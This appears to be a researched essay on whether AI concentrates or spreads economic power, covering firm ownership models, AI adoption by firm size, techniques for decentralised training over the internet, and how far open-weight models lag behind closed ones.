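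### How AI could reverse the result

Much local knowledge is tacit: people use it without being able to put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can extract some of it from sales records, transcripts and recordings of skilled people at work, and can also find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now work that out from sales data. Once such knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

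Headquarters also has to be able to use what it collects. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, the condition for central ownership becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with λ at 1.5 and α at 0.1, the threshold is 2.2 if headquarters can follow 50 cafés, so the condition fails. The condition holds once headquarters can follow 74. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can read thousands of pages at once and search much larger stores of data.

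The formula also implies that a manager's ability to operate independently does less to protect local ownership in a large chain than in a small one. With α at 0.5, a headquarters that can follow every café needs a λ above 2.5 if there are two cafés but only about 1.51 if there are a hundred. This result assumes that the gain from coordination is the same however many cafés headquarters directs, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

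The model ranks arrangements by the total value they create, so central ownership can rank highest even if it leaves managers worse off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the political effects separately. Firms that grow this way could lobby more effectively, and some would also control what the public reads. People with less say over their work may have less reason to acquire skills, which could eventually weaken democracy.

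### Evidence from earlier technology

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take some of their evidence from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a computer system at headquarters that prescribed when each store should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what every store would stock.

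The largest retailers grew over the same period. The four biggest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the average share of an industry held by its four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew, mainly in sales rather than staff.

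Most of this growth happened before language models existed. Large firms grew as information processing became cheaper, but other things also helped them, including a wave of acquisitions by private equity funds. Market shares also do not show who makes the decisions inside a firm.

A 2019 working paper from the US Census Bureau, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, has more direct evidence on that. It covers more than 25,000 factories in 2010 and 2015, and finds that those using predictive analytics, software that forecasts from data, tended to have less delegated authority. This is a correlation, and factories in stable industries used the software most. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so he would have expected central control to be easiest in stable industries.

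None of this evidence concerns AI that could replace a manager entirely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention one early trial, in which Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop. The shop made no profit, and the model made some absurd decisions. One shop in 2025 is weak evidence about later systems, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not continue once AI becomes more powerful.

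### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge is hard to record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples are rare medical cases, unusual tastes and what people sense by touch or from a face. They expect this category to shrink as AI improves, though local judgement may remain especially useful in times of upheaval.

Other decisions must be made too quickly to rely on a distant computer. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. But moving the computing onto the rover does not spread power, because the space agency that owns the rover still decides what it is for.

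Law and custom can also keep decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing can leave decisions with professionals who hold much of the local knowledge. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do the job better. These limits need not weaken as AI improves, but people have to keep defending them. The paper's published abstract gives more weight to such choices than the September 2025 draft did, stating that powerful AI "can shift" control to the centre rather than that it "shifts" it.

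Whether local knowledge can be transferred also depends partly on whether the people who hold it choose to share it. A café owner who refuses to share her sales records keeps some of her knowledge from headquarters, whatever AI could do with it. Her bargaining position then depends on whether she can still refuse, which she may not be able to do if her franchise contract requires her to share the records or her payment system already sends them to headquarters.

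*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) restates a more basic objection from Hayek's followers, that a planner has to discover knowledge as well as compute with it, and that people's preferences and opportunities change while the system is running. More computing power does not supply a fact that nobody has yet discovered. If a café manager tries a new dish, her customers' reaction is information that was not in any database before. However, a chain could run such trials in a thousand cafés at once, so discovery is not limited to small firms. Separate owners add the freedom to try something that headquarters would have rejected.

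Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could decentralise decisions as well as centralise them. In a franchise, the people with tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains often work at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes that expertise transferable, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it.

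Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge flowing in this direction, but expect headquarters to keep the advantage where the gains from coordination are large. In their model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α. If λ stays at 1.5, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the condition for central ownership fail. AI may well raise λ, K and α together, and the model cannot predict which will rise fastest.

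Goldfarb also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions. These sellers are independent of a retail chain, but most would struggle if the platform excluded them. Similarly, a restaurant owner who gets her forecasts from an AI company has a high α only while the company continues to serve her or she can switch to a competitor. Goldfarb therefore makes his argument conditional on several competing models remaining available.

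### AI adoption and firm size in 2026

Large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. In a survey covering December 2025 to May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Use grew over the period only among firms with 20 or more employees. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, according to *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026).

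These figures count any use at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or finance. Firms that use AI more extensively also tend to be large. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that American public companies that bought OpenAI's workplace product were bigger and more valuable than those that had not, though some of the others may have used a competitor's product.

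Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), however, found in *Prompted to Start* that after the release of ChatGPT, the number of start-ups rose by 20% in American industries whose tasks people often give to AI, relative to industries where they seldom do. The new firms were smaller, and more of them appeared in places with little venture capital. Bena and colleagues cite similar evidence from China. Their results do not show how many of the new firms will last or take customers from large companies.

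If AI favoured the firms that adopted it first, industries that used more of it should have become more concentrated. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) tested this using job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries whose AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more than average. Between 2019 and 2025, the link was close to zero. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose with AI hiring in both periods.

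Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first and gain market share. Smaller firms follow as AI becomes cheaper, and win back some of that share. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms have adopted AI. About 18% of American firms have already done so.

That is encouraging for small firms, but job advertisements are a poor guide to their use of AI. A shop can subscribe to a chatbot without advertising for an AI engineer, and the concentration figures cover only listed companies. The model also assumes that new AI producers can enter the market until profits only just cover the cost of entry, which is hard to reconcile with the small number of frontier developers. An OECD working paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting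 older, non-generative AI was not associated with a significant rise in market power. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was concentrated, and large incumbents often bought AI start-ups.

"Firm size" can also mean either output or number of employees, and AI could raise one while lowering the other. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies run by one person. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. A thousand such companies would spread ownership more widely than one giant company would, but each owner would need far fewer people's cooperation than the head of an ordinary firm does.

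The size of firms could also change direction as AI improves. Ronald Coase famously asked why one giant firm does not employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, answer that coordination becomes harder as a firm grows. They distinguish competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their worked example, the most productive size for a firm is:

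m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Here m is the number of workers and y measures how well they coordinate. Competence does not appear in the formula, because better workers raise output at every size. When y is 0.75, as it is for most of the human workers in the example, the best size is 6 workers. It rises to 34 when y is 0.95 and to 174 when y is 0.99. When y is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and only the size of the market limits its growth.

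Imas and colleagues suggest, as scenarios rather than forecasts, that firms could shrink at first if AI is competent but coordinates poorly, because one manager can do more with AI agents. Once AI coordinates well enough, there could be a sudden shift to giant firms. In tests from 2025, teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing over work. OpenAI researchers who have run thousands of agents together on open mathematical problems still describe coordination as difficult. If this account is right, we can infer little from the small start-ups of 2026 about how large firms will become once AI agents work together better than people do.

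## Training models on computers that many people own

Universities, small companies and individuals collectively own many capable chips. But the chips are in different buildings, connected only by the ordinary internet, so their owners cannot easily use them together as a company uses a data centre. Decentralised training is an attempt to overcome this problem. If it worked at the scale of frontier models, people outside the large companies could make the next model themselves instead of waiting for somebody else to release one.

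### Why training needs fast connections

Engineers usually train large models using data parallelism, which means putting a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and giving each copy different text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one number for every weight that shows how that weight should change. The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and move on to the next batch of text. The copies have to stay identical, so every group waits for the average before it continues.

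The time that one round of averaging takes is roughly:

2 × N × b / B

Here N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per gradient value, and B is the connection speed in bits per second. The factor of 2 is there because each machine has to send its gradient and receive the average.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers and home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second, each round would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 rounds, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

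Data centres avoid slow communication between computers by using special cables. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Waiting for every computer also makes training fragile. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could use spare machines to restart from a saved copy. A network of volunteers, where someone might leave every few minutes, would spend most of its time restarting. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

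### Sending less data

The simplest remedy is to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. The researchers found that the machines could go up to 500 steps between synchronisations with a small loss of quality. Synchronising every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold and would bring Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years down to ten.

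The copies drift apart between synchronisations, and the drift does more damage as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the compute. In other words, the network needed 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, n participants need this many times the compute of a data centre:

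1.5^(log₈ n)

That is 2.25 times for 64 participants and about six times for 10,000. Epoch AI calls the sixfold figure a naive estimate because it extends a trend measured on a handful of participants to thousands.

Participants can also send fewer bits by rounding the numbers in their updates. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 cuts the traffic fourfold, and going to 4 cuts it eightfold, but rounding makes the update less accurate. Some researchers have tried a single bit per number, though nobody has yet shown that this works in large training runs.

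Sending only the largest changes reduces the data further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Each machine keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. The other machines still receive it late, and the record takes up memory.

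Lidin and colleagues also synchronised only once every 30 steps. These savings multiply, so the traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. The same reduction would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one year. However, each participant has to download everyone else's changes, so each download grows as more people join. Lidin and colleagues used at most 20 participants at a time.

Machines can also communicate while they compute. A later version of DiLoCo does this by synchronising one part of the model at a time, which avoids much of the communication delay.

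These methods have removed most of the waiting. The machines that trained Covenant-72B worked for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Those that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, worked for 38 minutes and then synchronised for about eight, so they were computing 82% of the time. These percentages do not count any loss of quality from compression or drift.

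### Splitting the model among machines

All the methods so far require every participant to hold a complete copy of the model. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, this meant that each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is developing a competing method, objects that such a network is open in principle but "almost no one can join".

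The alternative is to divide the model itself. A language model does its calculations in a series of layers. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The last machine measures the error, and the corrections travel back along the chain. A home computer can then help train a model far too large for its own memory.

But the machines now have to exchange data for every batch of text, and the whole chain runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Developers therefore compress the results that pass between stages. Macrocosmos reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, designs its models so that these results always fit into a much smaller set of numbers, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. This constraint also reduces the number of trainable parameters. Pluralis's 2026 model has 8.6 billion,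 while an unconstrained model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

Large models suit this approach better than small ones. Epoch AI notes that making a model's layers twice as wide doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Splitting each copy of the model across several computers should also reduce the penalty for drift, because the penalty depends on the number of complete copies. If 10,000 computers worked in groups of 100, with one copy per group, the formula above would give a penalty of about 2.5 instead of 6.

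Compression makes an even clearer difference when people only want to adapt an existing open-weight model. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026), compressing the traffic between stages made this up to nine times faster on slow connections. Compressing the traffic between copies as well made it more than 40 times faster.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid the exchange between stages altogether. They give each block of layers its own training goal, so a machine can improve its block without waiting for the others. Their model's error was about 3% higher than a conventionally trained model's, but their model was very small, and they trained the best version on a single chip. In their simulations of a slow network, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on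 time.

### Sharing out reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, and this work is much easier to divide among many computers than ordinary training is. A participant downloads a recent copy of the model, runs it on some problems and sends back its answers. The copy can be two to five updates old, so nobody has to wait for the latest version.

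The American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated attempts, and according to Epoch AI they did four times as much computing as the separate machines that updated the weights. Some of this work was wasted because the system discarded sets of attempts that contained nothing to learn from. The training machines also had to repeat part of the calculation with up-to-date weights.

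In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether decentralisation caused this or whether the problem affects this kind of training more generally. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

INTELLECT-2 also shows how much this method can depend on a large company. Its participants improved a model that Alibaba had paid to train, and they could do so only because Alibaba had released the weights.

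### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test three models trained over the internet and three trained in data centres. The compute figures in this table are based on the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the sensible continuation of a short passage. The scores are percentages.

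| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^23 | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
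| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 chips, did worse than Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. LLaMA-2-7B is smaller, but Meta used about 40% more compute to train it. Epoch AI estimates from published test results that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute.

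Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, scored slightly below random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four answers per question. It also scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on every test despite having four times as many parameters. A competitor ran the tests on a version from early in a training run that was still under way, so the results may be a poor guide to the finished model's quality.

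Covenant-72B is the strongest of the three. Its developer, Covenant AI, claims that it is broadly competitive with models from data centres, and the comparison with K2 supports this. The two models were trained with similar amounts of compute, and Covenant-72B did better on three of the seven tests and worse on four. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on only two. Lidin and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training text and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of decentralisation. Covenant AI produced the scores itself, although anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

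In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 (Clark, 2026). It was trained on about 160 chips, whereas frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands, but Clark still counts it as a meaningful success for decentralised training.

Pluralis has tested much weaker hardware. One run, of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, used more than 1,700 consumer chips. Its next public run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens, using 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly gaming or workstation computers. These machines joined more than 600 times and left more than 600 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of data-centre chips would have.

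Avraham and colleagues report that the model's training error stayed close to a centrally trained version's. But the central version used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the harm from unreliable and unequal machines, not the harm from compression. Training of the central version also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Some of the largest models advertised in this field have had very little training. Macrocosmos calls Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model from mid-2026, the largest run over the open internet, but it processed only 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before the company stopped it to save money. The run used about 1/700 of the compute that went into Covenant-72B. Cruz presents it as a test of the system and says it trained at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in a data centre. At its rate of 9,000 tokens a second, it would need almost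 four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. 0G, a company with a competing system, advertises 107 billion parameters but describes the system as a general framework rather than a single training run.

### Who controlled these runs

Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" only if it has no central coordinator, and in mid-2025 they judged that nobody had fully achieved this. The 2026 training runs came closer in some ways, but their organisers kept a good deal of control.

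An open network needs protection against bad updates. When Macrocosmos opened an early version of its system to the public in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator checked whether participants' changes reduced the model's error on a sample of text. It penalised anyone whose changes helped more with random text than with the text they were supposed to be training on, because this suggested they had copied somebody else's work. A blockchain network recorded who took part and rewarded them. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run.

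Pluralis controlled which machines could join through a program it calls the Authorizer, which gave each admitted machine a temporary pass that Pluralis could decline to renew. People at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 were admitted at some point, with room for about 60 machines at a time. Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages, which together supplied about 30% of the computing power, and its machines did all the averaging.

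Pluralis could have assembled the complete model in this run, because it had machines in all seven stages and stored the saved copies, although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". The outsiders owned many of the machines but could not have continued without Pluralis. Pluralis hopes that later versions will make it impossible to extract the weights from the network.

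Control was more widely spread in the Covenant-72B run, but its participants exchanged updates through online storage from one company, Cloudflare. They could probably have switched providers if Cloudflare had refused to serve them, but replacing Nvidia, which made their chips, would have been harder. The 48 chips used for Orion-100B were in five data centres, but Macrocosmos rented all of them. One company was therefore in charge of that run, so it does not count as decentralised training in the sense used here.

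### Whether decentralised training could catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier run. Decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after this many years:

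ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

The time decentralised runs would need to catch up depends heavily on how fast they grow. At tenfold growth a year they would need ten years, and at fivefold they would never catch up. Matching the quality of frontier models would take longer than matching their compute. With a sixfold penalty for drift, the effective gap becomes 6,000-fold and would take about 6.3 years to close.

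So far the trend has not held. Twentyfold growth from Epoch AI's starting point would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest of the runs above, used about a twentieth of that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so the gap was at least as wide in late 2026 as a year before.

Epoch AI also doubts that such fast growth could last long enough, because a decentralised network has to find its chips somewhere. It considers three possible limits:

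- **Volunteers.** Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is the largest project of this kind. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the frontier models of 2023 and early 2024 used. Kryś and colleagues warn that training an AI model is a very different task, so the real figure could be lower.
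- **Paid participants.** The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.
- **All AI chips.** The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025, and the largest single data centre had less than 2% of them. Many of the others may stand idle for long periods, but their owners would have to agree to lend them.

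Epoch AI thinks the largest decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain their current growth rate for another three to six years. It does not expect decentralised training to reach the frontier this decade.

Supporters rely most on the example of Bitcoin. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), a founding statement for Pluralis, concedes that volunteers alone could not compete. At its peak, the volunteer network Folding@home had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. But Bitcoin's operators, who expect to be paid, used an average of 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's new chips would need. Long argues that a network of this size could train the best models, and that people would then pay to use them even if the training was inefficient.

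The comparison has become weaker since Long made it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which reduced Bitcoin's lead over a single company to about ninefold. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than all of Bitcoin's machines are worth. Those machines cannot train AI models, so anyone building a training network would have to persuade people to buy new ones. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known decentralised AI start-ups had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025.

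A rich donor can currently provide more compute than any of these networks. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of compute from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B took. The public can inspect the project's code, experiments and training records, but the next model of this size will need another gift.

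Decentralised networks may find a use for models that are some way behind the frontier. Epoch AI expects better chips and training methods to keep these models from falling too far behind. Clark can imagine many of them running on people's own devices, while the strongest models remain in the cloud. That would let the networks survive but put little pressure on frontier companies.

### How large companies use the same methods

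Much of the research on decentralised training comes from Google DeepMind and Meta. Large companies are running short of places with enough electricity for a giant data centre, and these methods help them divide training among several of their own sites (multi-site training).

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an extreme case with data centres next to 23 American gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the data centres would use 10 gigawatts. In about 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the size of the largest run at the time of the study.

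The company would connect the sites with a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre carrying 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of the home connections in Epoch AI's other example. Each batch of text would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and synchronising the sites would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during synchronisation, training would take at most 5% longer.

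The fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The computers would cost about another $150 billion. A company with that much money can solve the communication problem by buying fibre, without using DiLoCo or compressing anything.

Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google and OpenAI have trained models across several data centres, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one, and to use many sites mainly for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts. Long-distance links can fail, permits for fibre across several states take work, and a future training method might need more communication than the links allow.

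Low-communication methods make training across several sites cheaper and more reliable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one such method that keeps working when some of the hardware fails and produces models about as good as ordinary training does. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a test of this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and needed 236 times less bandwidth than the usual method.

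Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay in the lead because they can quickly adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make. A better way to compress updates might let a network of small owners train a model they could not have trained before, and also let Google connect two more data centres in the same month. The small owners would then depend less on others for models of that size, but they would be no closer to the frontier.

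Governments would find it harder to apply rules based on large data centres to training that takes place on thousands of small computers.

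## What open-weight models spread and what they leave concentrated

People can have a capable model of their own without training one, because several companies publish the weights of models they trained in their own data centres. These models are far stronger than any that a decentralised network has trained. The leading open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot began selling access to it on 24 October and published the weights eleven days later, meeting the deadline given in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

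### What a holder can do without permission

Anyone with enough hardware can run a published model privately. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for starting a server. Whatever users type then stays on the operator's own machines, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and Moonshot cannot refuse a request or raise the price. The operator also has some choice of chips. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Huawei announced that its processors could run the model too.

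Holders can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a short time on their own examples. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to add to them. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. If the correction is the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, engineers train only about 262,000 numbers, or 1/256 as many. A clinic could use this method to teach a model its record format, and others use it to remove a model's safeguards.

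Finally, anyone with a copy of the model can keep it for as long as they like. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. The model works without a signal, so no supplier can interrupt it.

The law may still limit what holders do with the weights. Some developers allow any use, while others restrict use or forbid commercial use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer could sue a hospital that broke its licence, but it could not delete the hospital's copy of the weights.

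### What the weights leave out

Nobody can work out from a model's weights all the text, practice problems and failed experiments that went into making it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open-source software. People who download such a model can adapt it, but they don't have what they would need to recreate it.

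The publisher also decides which abilities the weights contain. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the later stages of training because it planned to publish the model. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of breaking into software fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. There may be good reasons for that choice, but one company made it for everyone who uses the model.

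David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made an early and influential version of this criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but argue that openness alone does little to reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies still control most of the data, paid labour and computing that AI requires. Openness can even help those companies. Meta and Google created the two best-known free software kits for building AI models, so people who learn to use them produce work that fits easily into those companies' systems. Zhang (2026), in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, similarly complains that using a model has become easy while making one remains almost impossible.

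Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in October 2023 that if regulation ended open models, a small number of companies would control AI and, through it, much of what people read and see. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a US House committee in June 2023 that openness spreads AI's economic gains by letting hundreds of thousands of small companies build with it, and makes developers more accountable because outsiders can examine their work. Both men had an interest in open models, since Meta was publishing its models at the time and Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share models.

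The two sides are partly making different comparisons. LeCun compares a world with open models to one in which a few companies decide who may use AI, and by that standard published weights clearly spread power. Widder and colleagues compare a world with open models to one in which many people could build AI for themselves, which published weights have done little to bring about. How much the difference matters depends on how good the published models are and whether companies keep publishing them.

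### How far behind the best open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. For each open model, Raschka found the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

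This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its own index, which combines the results of many tests. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. By this generous rule, the average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. When the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average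 lag for 2026 rose to six months.

Open models are further behind on some specialised tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model at cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute found a slightly shorter lag than Barry's 6-7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result for a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

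| What the test measured | When | Lag of the best open model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, generous rule | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, strict rule | January–May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
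| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

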